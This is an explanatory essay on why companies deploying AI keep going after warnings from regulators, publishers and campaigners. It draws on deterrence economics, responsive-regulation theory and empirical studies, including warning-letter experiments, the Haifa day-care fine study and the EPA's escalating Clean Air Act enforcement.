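# Why AI deployers ignore repeated warnings, and what deterrence research suggests

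## How warnings and penalties are supposed to change a company's behaviour

Deterrence is the use of threatened penalties to discourage unlawful conduct. Economists and legal scholars have studied how it works on companies for more than half a century, mostly in pollution control, workplace safety, price-fixing and fraud. AI companies are a newer case. Regulators, publishers, rivals and campaigners repeatedly tell them to stop practices such as copying articles without a licence or collecting photographs of faces from the web. Some companies stop, but others continue after several warnings, and courts occasionally find that they were entitled to. Whether continuing makes sense for a company depends partly on the kind of warning it has received.

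### What a warning obliges a company to do

A developer is a company that builds an AI model or system. A deployer puts one into use, whether or not it built it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program is only a deployer, while a company that trains a language model and runs its own chatbot on it is both. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. According to a table of the Act's definitions from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, "providers" develop a system and put it on the market under their own name, while "deployers" use a system under their authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The term "deployer" is recent in EU law. Yesiltuna (2026) found only one earlier use, in a non-binding recital.

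A warning is any notice that tells a company to stop or change its conduct but imposes no penalty itself. The most familiar kind is the private demand, a letter from a publisher's or a rival's lawyers, often headed "cease and desist". The letter cannot create a legal duty, so conduct that was lawful before it arrived usually stays lawful afterwards. The recipient may also dispute the demand, as the AI search company Perplexity did when Amazon told it to keep its shopping agent out of Amazon's store. But the letter may withdraw a permission on which the conduct depended, and it makes it hard for the recipient to plead ignorance later, which can raise the damages in a copyright case.

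Website owners also post warnings for software to read. The most common is robots.txt, a text file that lists the parts of a site that crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) should leave alone. Obeying it is a convention, not a general legal duty. EU copyright law is a partial exception because it lets rightsholders opt their works out of text and data mining by machine-readable means. A company that ignores a valid opt-out may lose the exemption that made its copying lawful. A campaign group's public alert creates no legal duty anywhere, so its effect depends on the customers, journalists and officials who read it.

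Regulators' letters vary the most in legal force, even when they arrive on the same letterhead. An official who writes to express concern is explaining how the agency interprets the law, which binds the company with or without the letter. But if the agency issues an order under a statutory power, disobeying that order is itself a breach.

A sender who doubts that a warning will work can put up a technical barrier that makes the unwanted conduct harder, such as blocking a crawler or requiring a login.

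### The expected penalty

Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the standard account of why anyone would ignore a threat of punishment. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of an article from 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, on this view, and not in their basic motives. Becker meant the analysis to cover white-collar offences as well as robbery. Let p be the probability of conviction, f the punishment in money terms, Y the income from the offence, and U the value the offender puts on income. Then:

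expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For a company that neither seeks nor avoids risk, this reduces to comparing two sums. The company complies if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from carrying on. Becker's formula leaves out time, which matters a good deal when the profit comes now and the fine comes years later, so a discount for delay goes in as well:

expected penalty = chance of paying × fine ÷ (1 + yearly discount rate)^years of delay

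A regulator can vary three things about a penalty: its certainty (how likely it is), its severity (how large it is) and its speed (how soon it follows the conduct).

Suppose a company can earn $50 million by launching a product before it has dealt with a regulator's objections. The fine for doing so is $100 million, twice the gain, but the company thinks it has a 10% chance of having to pay, and payment would be due three years from now. The expected fine is therefore $10 million. The company discounts future money at 20% a year, a high but plausible rate for a young company whose investors expect fast growth. Discounting over three years divides the expected fine by 1.728, which makes it equivalent to about $5.8 million today, compared with a gain of $50 million.

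The regulator then sends a warning, and the company raises its estimate of the chance of a penalty to 30%. This triples the expected penalty, but the company still launches.

| Chance of paying | Fine | Delay | Expected penalty | Deters a $50 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million | 3 years | $5.8 million | No |
| 30% | $100 million | 3 years | $17.4 million | No |
| 10% | $864 million | 3 years | $50 million | Just |
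| 86.4% | $100 million | 3 years | $50 million | Just |
| 50% | $100 million | None | $50 million | Just |

The last row shows that if the company had to pay at once, an even chance of a penalty would be enough to deter it. Plaintiffs seek the same speed when they ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops the conduct during the lawsuit. An injunction cuts off the profit immediately, whereas the company pays a fine only later.

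A warning affects the first column. The company now knows that somebody has noticed, but not whether the sender will sue or open a case, win it, and then collect. Odds of 50%, 50% and 40% at those three steps multiply to the 10% in the example. The odds can also fall if warnings are not followed up, since a company that has received ten letters and no lawsuit may reasonably treat the eleventh letter as weaker evidence of trouble than the first. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) lists a metal-plating firm in Denver whose vice-president let zinc, cadmium and other metals run into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings over ten years. That case eventually ended in a $250,000 fine and a twelve-month sentence.

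Doubling either the chance of conviction or the punishment doubles the expected penalty. People with experience of the courts commonly believe that certainty deters more than severity, and Becker showed that this implies offenders like risk. If they dislike it, a given percentage rise in the punishment deters them more than the same percentage rise in the chance of conviction. Becker also concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the state does best to let the chance of conviction fall towards zero and raise the fine to match, because catching and convicting offenders costs money and raising a fine costs very little.

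Penalties may also influence companies other than the one punished. This is called general deterrence, as distinct from specific deterrence, which is the effect on the punished company itself. General deterrence depends on more conditions because, as Thornton and colleagues point out, other firms have to hear of the case and believe that it bears on them. They also suggest that news of a penalty may have effects other than fear, such as reminding a well-meaning company to check its routines or reassuring one that has already paid for compliance that the spending was sensible.

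### When the necessary fine is too large to pay

Becker's advice to set fines very high does not work when a company cannot pay a fine large enough to deter it, a problem that the law professor John Coffee called the "deterrence trap". In *No Soul to Damn* (1981), Coffee gave the example of a company that stands to gain $1 million. If the risk of being caught is 25%, the fine must be $4 million for the expected penalty to equal the gain. If the risk is 8%, the fine must be $12.5 million. A company with only $10 million cannot pay that much, so no fine can deter it. An individual in the same position would still fear prison, but a company cannot be imprisoned, and Coffee thought that the stigma of conviction also affects a company less than a person.

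The same is true of the invented AI company if it is worth $400 million in total. An $864 million fine would deter it no more than a $400 million one. A 10% chance of losing everything in three years' time is equivalent to losing only about $23 million today, so the company still expects to profit from launching early.

Coffee expected the odds of punishment to be normally low, because the victims of many corporate offences never learn of them. People may not know that they overpaid because of a price-fixing ring, or that a product they bought was toxic. When a company has been warned, someone already knows about the problem, but the odds of punishment can still be low if whoever sent the warning is unlikely to sue or to win.

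How far the trap applies today depends on the size of the company. The largest technology firms could pay $864 million, so the statutory maximum, or officials' reluctance to impose it, is more likely to limit their fines. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) gives several reasons for this reluctance: authorities worry about harming employees and other bystanders, politicians protect companies they consider important, and a rich company can make a case too slow and expensive for a poorer agency. Limited liability and bankruptcy also cap what the company's owners can lose, so shareholders may come to regard fines as a cost of doing business.

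Punishing managers instead of the company can also fail to deter harm, because the company sets their pay. Admati and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a manager divides a company's activity between something that benefits society and something that harms it, while the company sets the manager's pay, in stock, to maximise profit after fines. Higher fines reduce the harm if the pay contract stays the same, but the company can rewrite it. If the government fines the manager personally, the company can cancel part or all of the deterrent by offering a larger stake in the profits, insurance, or a promise to cover the loss. Discounts for companies that report themselves can also backfire, by making the misconduct more profitable before anyone reports it. The model assumes that enforcement is too weak to begin with, so it shows how a tougher policy could fail but not how often one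 does.

Coffee's solution was the "equity fine", which a company pays in newly issued shares instead of cash. The state can then collect part of the value of the company's future earnings without taking the cash that pays wages. Forty years later, Coffee (2021) was still arguing for equity fines, and remarked that cash fines now seemed mainly to raise the share price. Prices would be likely to rise if investors had feared something worse.

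### Other reasons for carrying on

All of this assumes that a company calculates whether breaking a rule is worthwhile. Robert Kagan and John Scholz, political scientists who interviewed American regulators and the businesses they inspected, thought this was only sometimes true. Their 1984 typology, which Baldwin and Black (2008) take up in *Really Responsive Regulation*, distinguishes companies that break rules out of calculation, those that disagree with the rule, and those that are incompetent because they have failed to understand or organise themselves. Deterrence suits the first group, negotiation the second, and teaching the third. Kagan and Scholz argued that the wrong treatment does harm, because fining a company for breaking a rule its managers sincerely think absurd may lead it to resist all the rules.

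A company's behaviour can help show which explanation applies. A calculating company should change course when the odds of a penalty or the size of the fine change, and should take little notice of advice. An internal memo comparing the likely fine with the launch revenue would be close to proof. A company that disagrees with the rule tends to argue openly and go to court early, and if it loses it obeys, even when the fine is trivial. An incompetent company commits violations that save it nothing, and it improves after somebody explains the rule but not after somebody raises the penalty.

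Baldwin and Black observe that competition often puts much more pressure on a company than its regulator does. If part of the $50 million in the worked example is business that a rival would take while the company waited, the company gains more from ignoring the warning when its rivals comply less. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls in the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the 5% got caught. A company in that 75% should stop when the regulator binds its competitors on the same day, but should be much slower to stop if it has to do so alone.

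A company may also honestly doubt that its conduct is illegal. Coffee noted that safety and environmental offences often depend on questions of judgement, so managers can persuade themselves that a violation isn't one. With a new technology, there may be no court ruling to consult, and a 10% chance of paying may reflect a lawyer's fair judgement that the conduct is probably legal. Evidence of such doubt would be a company stopping in countries where the law is clear and continuing where it is not, or changing its practice after a court rules against someone else.

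These categories are hard to tell apart. Managers who broke a rule to save money may persuade themselves afterwards that the rule was unreasonable, so a company's public statements are weak evidence of its motive. How it behaves when only one condition changes is better evidence, but that seldom happens in real cases. The categories may not even be distinct. Baldwin and Black cite research on nursing homes that questioned this, and a regulator may well find all of them in one firm.

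### The enforcement pyramid

If a regulator cannot tell in advance why a company is ignoring it, it needs an approach that works reasonably well whatever the reason. The lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed one, under the name of responsive regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argued that a regulator should begin with persuasion and escalate only when the company does not cooperate. They drew the available measures as a pyramid, with the width of each layer standing for how often the regulator uses it. From the base upwards, their example runs:

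1. **Persuasion.** Inspectors explain, advise and ask. Most enforcement happens at this level.
2. **Warning letter.** The agency puts its demand in writing, with the next step in view.
3. **Civil penalties.** The company pays money, without a criminal trial.
4. **Criminal prosecution.** In the United States this may end in a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend the charges while the company pays, reforms and stays out of trouble for a set term.
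5. **Temporary shutdown.** The agency closes the plant or suspends the licence to operate.
6. **Loss of the licence.** The company can no longer do business in that field.

The specific levels vary by industry and matter less than the overall shape. Parker's *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (2021) gives negotiation and settlement their own level and puts warning letters alongside administrative penalties. Few AI companies need a licence to operate, so the closest equivalent to the top level for their products is an access block, an order or measure that removes a product from a market or cuts users off from it.

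Ayres and Braithwaite also described a second pyramid, for whole industries. The government first leaves an industry to regulate itself. If that fails, it requires each firm to write its own rules, which the government approves and enforces. The next level is ordinary regulation with discretionary punishment, and the last is regulation with automatic punishment. The threat of moving up gives a trade association a reason to discipline members whose conduct would bring stricter regulation on the whole industry.

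They reached "persuasion first" by two routes. One was John Scholz's work in game theory, which treated regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side gains by cheating a cooperative partner, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. A strategy called tit-for-tat often does well when the game is repeated. The regulator cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes it, and cooperates again as soon as the company does. Forgiveness is harder to keep up than punishment when the company is a repeat offender, meaning one that authorities sanction again after an earlier sanction (studies differ on whether the second offence must be of the same kind).

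The other route is persuasion, which can work even when a company isn't weighing penalties against profits. Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and following inspectors around nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Ayres and Braithwaite report that for-profit nursing homes quite often agreed to expensive changes in places where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. Managers explained that it was the law, or that it was best for the residents. Becker's model does not easily account for that. Managers who think of themselves as responsible people resent an inspector who treats them as crooks, and they may stop policing themselves. Punishment is also expensive, and Ayres and Braithwaite say a mining inspectorate that prosecutes by reflex will spend more time in court than in mines. Parker adds that coercion looks fairer to the company and its peers when the regulator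 has tried talking first.

Persuasion alone would fail with companies that care only about money, so the pyramid has severe penalties at the top. The claim is that regulators can rely on persuasion only if they can also impose such penalties. These must be penalties they could really use. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air will almost never do it, because that penalty is politically impossible for most offences, and broadcasters know this. Intermediate penalties give the regulator something it can plausibly do next.

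Escalating penalties also address stalling. Ayres and Braithwaite cite other researchers' finding that a rational firm may delay even when complying is worth the cost, because delay postpones the expense and may win concessions. In the worked example, three years of delay reduced the weight of the fine by 42%. A regulator can cancel that advantage by increasing penalties and inspections the longer the company holds out. If a company is too stubborn or has too poor judgement to respond to any penalty, the most severe measures stop the conduct without relying on incentives.

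A regulator's influence depends a good deal on how powerful it appears. The British water-pollution inspectors whom the sociologist Keith Hawkins studied could threaten only derisory fines, and they got their way largely by making prosecution sound inevitable and humiliating. Such a bluff works only until a company with good lawyers challenges it. An agency can also weaken its own threat. Ayres and Braithwaite wondered how much harm it did the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal when its chairman told the press in 1987 that gaps in the law had made it "a toothless tiger". Their evidence that a tall enforcement pyramid works was thin. Among 96 Australian agencies, those with the most drastic powers hardly ever used them, but the data could not show whether those agencies got better compliance than the rest. Braithwaite lists later studies that he thinks support the theory.

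Baldwin and Black raise several objections. Where the risk is catastrophic, a regulator may need to skip the milder measures and go straight to the severe ones. Returning to milder measures later is difficult, because punishment damages the relationship that persuasion depends on. And if the regulator already knows that a group of firms will not listen, starting with advice wastes time. Ayres and Braithwaite would probably answer that regulators are worse at spotting such firms than they think, and that treating a cooperative company as a bad one also does harm.

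They also concede that tit-for-tat works only in a continuing relationship. A company that expects to deal with a regulator only once has no future cooperation to lose, and if it cares only about profit, it will cheat every time. Their example was a one-off customs offender in a foreign country. An AI company with users in a country where it has no office or assets is in a similar position. Private parties that send warnings have a related problem. A publisher or campaign group has no licence to revoke, so it must escalate through letters, technical barriers and lawsuits, and a court decides how far the escalation can go.

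## What studies of corporate deterrence and responsive regulation find

Ayres and Braithwaite had little evidence that regulators do better when they combine persuasion with penalties, but other researchers have since tested parts of the idea. In *What Works?*, a meta-analysis, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) pooled 80 results from 58 studies. They sorted government actions into four types: passing laws, punishing offenders through prosecutions and fines, routine supervision such as inspections, and combinations of these. At the company level, neither laws nor punishments alone had a statistically significant effect. Routine supervision did in some kinds of study but not in others. Only combinations consistently deterred both companies and the individuals working in them.

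One research team concluded that a mixture of measures would probably have the biggest impact, and compared this approach to responsive regulation. But CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates anti-crime practices, rates corporate deterrence strategies "Ineffective" based on the same team's research.

### Two verdicts on the same research

CrimeSolutions relied on an earlier version of the review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), written for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews on social policy. The table gives the review's company-level averages from cross-sectional studies, which compare companies at a single point in time. A positive number means less offending. A "gap" is the difference between two groups of companies, in standard deviations. A "correlation" measures how consistently offending falls as the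 treatment increases.

| Treatment | Results averaged | Measure | Average effect | Significant? | Listed by CrimeSolutions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5 | Gap | 0.021 | Narrowly not | Yes |
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | Correlation | 0.083 | No | Yes |
| Punitive sanctions | 5 | Gap | 0.204 | No | No |
| Regulatory policy | 18 | Correlation | −0.061 | No | Yes |
| Regulatory policy | 8 | Gap | 0.871 | Yes | No |
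| Multiple treatments | 6 | Correlation | 0.114 | Yes | No |

CrimeSolutions lists three results, all nonsignificant, and omits both of the significant ones. Where a treatment had two sets of studies, the site used the larger, which is defensible, but it left out multiple treatments altogether. It also rates the strategies ineffective against individual offending, although it examined only company-level outcomes.

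"Ineffective" is too strong even for the three results on the list. A nonsignificant result leaves chance as a possible explanation but doesn't show that a measure does nothing. All five results for laws pointed towards deterrence, and their average narrowly missed the usual 0.05 significance threshold (p = 0.054). But an effect of 0.021 standard deviations, even if real, is too small to matter much to a regulator.

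The way Simpson and colleagues wrote up the 2014 version of their review may have encouraged the rating. They left multiple treatments out of the executive summary's main results and called their basic findings "inconclusive". They also concluded that regulatory policy had no significant effect except on individuals, although their results chapter reports the 0.871. Two years later, they included the combined result in the article's abstract and described the effect of regulatory policy on companies as significant, if inconsistent. The set of studies had also changed, from 106 in six categories of treatment to 58 in four, according to the Justice Department's library. The library's abstract of the review also describes the effect of combined measures as "small but consistent", which is hard to reconcile with the rating on the department's other website.

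Other assessors have also rated the two versions of the review differently. In evidence maps from 3ie, an organisation that promotes impact evaluation, Simpson and colleagues' Campbell report has a "High" confidence rating and Schell-Busey and colleagues' journal article has a "Low" one. This may be because the Campbell report is better documented, with 105 pages including its coding rules, compared with 30 pages for the article. The team published a protocol for an updated review in 2020 but does not seem to have published the update.

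The combined effect is small. A correlation of 0.114 accounts for a little over 1% of the variation in offending between companies. Of the 25 averages calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence and four were significant. About one in 25 should be significant by chance. Two of the four were for multiple treatments, which makes chance a less likely explanation for those two, but the studies behind them have other problems.

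### What comparisons at one point in time cannot show

Inspectors tend to visit the companies that worry them most. Suppose four inspections cut one factory's violations from ten a year to six, while a second factory commits two violations and gets no inspections. A researcher who compares the two at the end of the year finds more violations at the inspected factory and may conclude that inspections cause violations, when they prevented four. This targeting might explain why the correlation for regulatory policy came out slightly negative. Simpson and colleagues also suggested that beyond some "tipping point" more regulation makes companies defiant, but they called this pure conjecture.

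Studies can also overstate deterrence. A company that regulators prosecute usually gets bad publicity, and its behaviour may change because of the publicity rather than the punishment. The review found larger deterrent effects in studies of punishment that did not control for other influences, which is consistent with those influences causing some of the apparent effect. Studies that asked people about their own conduct also tended to find stronger deterrence than studies that used official records.

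Researchers can deal with part of this by following the same companies over time. The review had only two results from such studies to average for punishment at the company level and six for regulatory policy, and it found no significant effect in either case. It had too few to average for multiple treatments. The review therefore cannot show whether a company changed after a regulator added a second measure to the first, let alone which measure should come first.

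"Multiple treatments" is also a looser category than it sounds. Simpson and colleagues used it when a study had merged several measures into one score and they could not separate them, such as a survey that adds together managers' answers about the likelihood of prosecution and the likelihood of inspection. A merged score may predict behaviour better because it averages out the errors in each answer. Simpson and colleagues acknowledged that the result might reflect the kind of studies in the category. Published studies of multiple treatments also found significantly stronger effects than unpublished ones, which could mean that weaker results were less likely to be published.

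In *Deterring Corporate Crime*, the editorial that introduced the later article, the criminologist Raymond Paternoster (2016) called the article's technical work competent. He also noted that supporters of evidence-based policy want meta-analyses to summarise existing practice and randomised experiments in future studies to support firm conclusions about cause. By that standard the corporate evidence is at an early stage. Even careful averaging of correlational studies does not support causal conclusions as firmly as experiments do, and where Simpson and colleagues could compare the two kinds of study, the experiments found weaker deterrence.

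John Braithwaite took a more favourable view in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016). He judged the conclusions credible within the "considerable limitations" of the data, and thought they would become more persuasive if criminologists looked beyond studies of corporate crime. He considered research linking inspections to fewer workplace injuries relevant, even though an injury is not an offence. Governments pass safety laws to prevent deaths and injuries, and a regulator that achieved perfect compliance without preventing any would have failed. This argument is a reasonable defence of inspections, but a less complete defence of mixed measures. Braithwaite acknowledged that researchers still had to find out which mixture works and how to combine punishment with persuasion. The enforcement pyramid prescribes a particular order of measures, so a finding that combined measures are associated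 with less offending supports it only weakly.

### Experiments with warning letters

Simpson and colleagues grouped actions that carry no punishment, such as warning letters and cease-and-desist orders, separately, but found too few studies to report an average. The best evidence on warnings comes from randomised experiments, mostly on small and ordinary businesses. Because the recipients are chosen at random, they should resemble the companies that get no letter, and any later difference is probably due to the letter.

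Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, scanned about 1.3 million German websites for a breach of data protection law. Website owners using Google Analytics, a visitor-tracking tool, had to switch on a setting that shortens visitors' IP addresses before Google stores them. About 13% of the sites had not done so. The researchers selected 4,594 owners and randomly varied whether each got a letter or an email, who sent it, and how it described the problem. A control group received no message. After about two months and one reminder, 56.6% of the contacted owners had complied, compared with 9.2% of the control group.

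Compliance depended heavily on the wording and the sender. In the first five weeks, about 30% of owners complied when the sender wrote only about visitors' privacy, 43% when the sender wrote that they were breaking the law, and 50% when the sender also mentioned the possible fines. Letters persuaded more owners than emails, and a university law group persuaded more than a computer science group. By the end, compliance ranged from 33.9% for the computer science group's emails about privacy to 76.3% for the law group's most successful letters. None of the senders could fine anyone, though a data protection authority or a competitor could have pursued the matter.

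Tax authorities have sent letters about more expensive obligations. Boning, Guyton and colleagues (2018), in *Heard it Through the Grapevine*, studied American firms at risk of not handing over the income and payroll taxes they withhold from employees. Some firms received a letter, others a visit from a revenue officer, and the rest neither. In Uganda, Almunia, Henning and colleagues (2025) compared the sales firms reported for value added tax with the purchases their customers reported. Where the figures did not match, the revenue authority sent the seller, the buyer or both a letter pointing out the discrepancy.

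| Experiment | Outcome | No contact | Letter or email | Visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maass and colleagues, Germany | Website complied by end of study | 9.2% | 56.6% | Not tested |
| Almunia and colleagues, Uganda | Tax report corrected | About 1.7% | 23.8% | Not tested |
| Boning and colleagues, United States | Firm paid any of the tax within a quarter | 58.3% | 61.7% | 71.0% |

The American letter raised payment by only 3.4 percentage points, while a visit raised it by 12.7. One explanation, based on Becker's model, is that a visit costs the agency more than a letter, so the agency looks more likely to pursue the case. The visits also had a small general deterrent effect, with other clients of the same tax preparers paying slightly more. In Uganda, the letter contained evidence against the recipient from a trading partner's records. Sellers made most of the corrections, even when only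 the buyer had received a letter, so some buyers evidently passed the warning on.

The German results are the most impressive, but complying was unusually easy. The setting was free, and half of the owners who fixed their sites did so within about two hours of first checking them with a tool the researchers provided. Nearly a fifth of the owners who answered a survey had not known that their site was running Google Analytics. These are Kagan and Scholz's incompetent offenders rather than the calculating ones. 260 owners wrote to thank the researchers, some with gifts. The improvement also lasted, with only 3.5% of the sites that had complied breaking the rule again seven months later.

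An AI company that copies articles to train a model knows what it is doing and would lose something by stopping. The payroll tax experiment is a closer comparison because the firms had to pay money, and its letter had by far the smallest effect. None of the three experiments tested a letter asking a company to give up a profitable line of business.

The German team had meant to repeat each owner's original wording in the reminder, but accidentally sent every owner on the law group's postal list a reminder that mentioned fines. About 45% of the remaining owners complied if both letters had mentioned fines, against 30 to 32% if only the reminder had. The groups were small and the comparison was unplanned. Maass and colleagues had no definite explanation, but they noticed that some recipients had begun to recognise the letterhead and no longer read the messages closely. If that explains the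 difference, a sender who starts with a mild letter may lose the reader's attention before mentioning fines.

### Whether escalation works

A reminder from a university is a mild form of escalation. The broadest survey of regulators with real powers is *Responsive regulation (4)*, a 2020 post on Regulatory Frontlines in which the regulation scholar Jeroen van der Heijden summarised his systematic review. Among more than 1,000 articles that cite Ayres and Braithwaite's book, he found 30 that directly assessed how well responsive regulation performs, covering 24 separate examples. It did better than alternatives such as uniform rule enforcement or leaving matters to the market in eight examples, and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference, or the outcome depended on how officials applied it and what other reforms were under way.

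The margin of eight to six could be due to chance. The count also gives equal weight to large and small successes. The successes include higher tax revenue in Florida and energy savings at Chinese firms, but also a modest gain in garment makers' compliance with human rights standards, and half of the successes are reported without figures. Many of the studies covered fewer than five years after the policy changed. Van der Heijden's own answer to whether responsive regulation works better than the alternatives was "it depends".

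According to van der Heijden, responsive regulation should work better when the regulator and the company deal with each other repeatedly, and when the whole industry knows that the regulator follows through. A reputation for softness probably undermines compliance. Although the usual advice is to start with persuasion, a fine at the very beginning can sometimes help by showing that the regulator is able to impose one. Where the rule of law is weak, companies may take a friendly approach as a sign that the regulator is easy to manipulate, so he suggests that regulators there may need to escalate early. Regulators may also pick easy cases and avoid hard ones for fear of making mistakes.

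Regulators may not follow the theory very often. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked firms how a regulator had reacted to them during an investigation and how they had reacted in turn. Few firms described anything like tit-for-tat. Where it did occur, there was slight evidence that it improved firms' behaviour but none that it changed their attitudes. A more conciliatory style, based on restorative justice, had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour. Ayres and Braithwaite hoped that regulators could improve both by combining persuasion with the threat of penalties. If attitudes and behaviour respond to different treatment, a company's expressions of regret after a friendly meeting are poor evidence that its conduct will change.

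Escalation can also make matters worse. Van der Heijden cites Mascini and van Wijk, who studied the Dutch food and product safety authority and warned of a "vicious circle of antagonism", in which a company that already distrusts the regulator faces harsh enforcement, becomes more distrustful, and so attracts harsher enforcement. Companies also tend to think that inspectors are being harsher than the inspectors intend, and those that know the rules least are the most likely to feel bullied. Van der Heijden recommends explaining the process at the start, so that a company knows what will follow if it does not cooperate. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, argued that tit-for-tat is most likely to succeed where the law matches what people already think is right, because regulators can then appeal to those beliefs to persuade them. That condition may be missing in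 disputes over AI training, where some developers sincerely believe that the copying is legitimate.

Some survey evidence favours cooperative enforcement. In *Coercive vs. cooperative enforcement*, Earnhart and Glicksman (2015) surveyed American chemical plants about their relations with water regulators. Plants with more cooperative relations had better environmental management, measured by how often they audited themselves. But well-run plants probably get on better with their regulators to begin with. The paper also cites contrary research, including a finding that Canadian pulp and paper mills, under a mostly cooperative regime, complied less than American ones.

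### When a small fine increases the offence

The next step after a warning is often a small fine, and a well-known experiment suggests that this can be worse than no fine. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived after the four o'clock closing time and a teacher had to stay behind. For four weeks they only counted the late pick-ups. They then introduced a fine in six randomly selected centres, of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. Twelve weeks later they removed it without explanation. The averages per centre per week were:

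| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. A common interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. At 10 shekels it was cheap, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what parents learned from the fine. The parents' contract gave a closing time but no consequence for missing it, so a parent who was often late might have worried that the centre would eventually expel the child. Once the manager announced the fine, parents had reason to think that this was the worst that could happen, and removing it did not bring back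 the earlier uncertainty. The gradual rise in lateness over the first few weeks fits this account, because parents seem to have tested how late they could be and met no further reaction.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated their experiment with records for each family in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*. They again found that lateness rose with the fine and did not fall afterwards. The increase was greatest among families who had often been late before. Similarly, a company that already breaks a rule regularly has the most to gain from learning that the penalty is low.

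Other fines on parents have worked. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which had been sending late parents a letter of reprimand. In January 2013 the town introduced a penalty that rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude the child as a last resort. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. There was no control group, and the town had also consulted parents and explained how lateness affected the staff, so the size of the penalty may not explain the whole drop. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Israeli situation to online survey respondents, who expected to be late less often when there was a fine. This is only weak evidence against the original result, because people may not be as punctual as they predict.

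Gneezy and Rustichini did not think every fine would have this effect, and accepted that a very large one would probably stop lateness altogether. The parents in their study were also certain to be caught, whereas a company may escape notice or win in court. A parent's guilt towards a particular teacher has no close equivalent in a company that receives a regulator's letter, although the nursing-home managers Braithwaite interviewed did feel something like it. The explanation based on information applies to companies more readily. A company's lawyers can look up the maximum fine in the statute, but not how much of it the regulator is willing to impose. Managers who feared a ban but receive a small fine may conclude that carrying on is safer than they thought. This is most likely with a new law, when nobody has yet seen what the regulator will do.

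## Rising fines for polluters and publicity for unsafe workplaces

A small fine is less likely to reassure a company that knows the next one will be much larger. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the Clean Air Act on this principle, inspecting plants more often and fining them more if they have already broken the rules. Most of the pooled research on mixed measures compared companies at a single point in time, but Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, followed the same plants for almost seven years and estimated what would happen if the EPA stopped escalating.

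### How a plant becomes a high priority violator

The EPA, together with the state agencies that do much of its enforcement, gives each plant one of three statuses. A plant is in compliance until an inspection or its own report reveals a violation. It then becomes a regular violator, or a "high priority violator" if the violation is serious enough or the plant keeps offending. During the study the EPA had fifteen criteria for high priority status. Some were clear-cut, such as building a major source of pollution without the required permit, while others left room for judgement, such as being a "chronic or recalcitrant violator". A high priority violator can leave the status only by resolving all its outstanding violations, including minor ones that would not have put it there.

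Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery that had recently committed only minor violations. In 2011, a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals, which made the refinery a high priority violator. In 2012 it had another minor release, similar to the earlier ones, but the fine was twice as large. More releases followed, under the same close scrutiny, until the refinery made two investments in pollution control and monitoring. It left high priority status in 2013.

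The table shows what happened to plants of each status in an average quarter, according to Blundell and colleagues. The average fine includes plants that paid nothing.

| Status | Received an inspection | Had a new violation | Received a fine | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | 0.3% | 0.15% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.75% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | 9.3% | 11.9% | $8,050 |

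The average fine, counting cases with no fine, was about 13 times as high for high priority violators as for regular ones. High priority violators were more than four times as likely to be fined, and their fines were about three times as large, so certainty rose more than severity. Worse conduct may explain part of the difference, and the researchers' model allows for this.

### Why a threat can cost less than a flat fine

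Blundell and colleagues use a two-period example to show why charging the same fine for every violation is wasteful. An inspector finds a violation in the first period, and the plant can then pay for a repair, which may fail. Another violation may occur in the second period. Pollution itself costs the plant nothing, so it pays for the repair only if this saves it enough in fines. The regulator also has a reason to keep fines low, because it would lose political support if it drove plants out of business over small offences.

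Suppose the repair costs $100,000 and works 80% of the time, and the chance of a new violation in the second period is 50%. The table shows the lowest fine that makes the repair worthwhile under each of three rules, and how much a plant that pays for the repair should still expect to pay in fines.

| What the regulator fines | Fine needed | Expected fines, first period | Expected fines, second period |
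|---|---|---|---|
| Every unresolved violation, in each period | $125,000 | $125,000 | $87,500 |
| Having two unresolved violations at once | $250,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Leaving a violation without attempting a repair | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |

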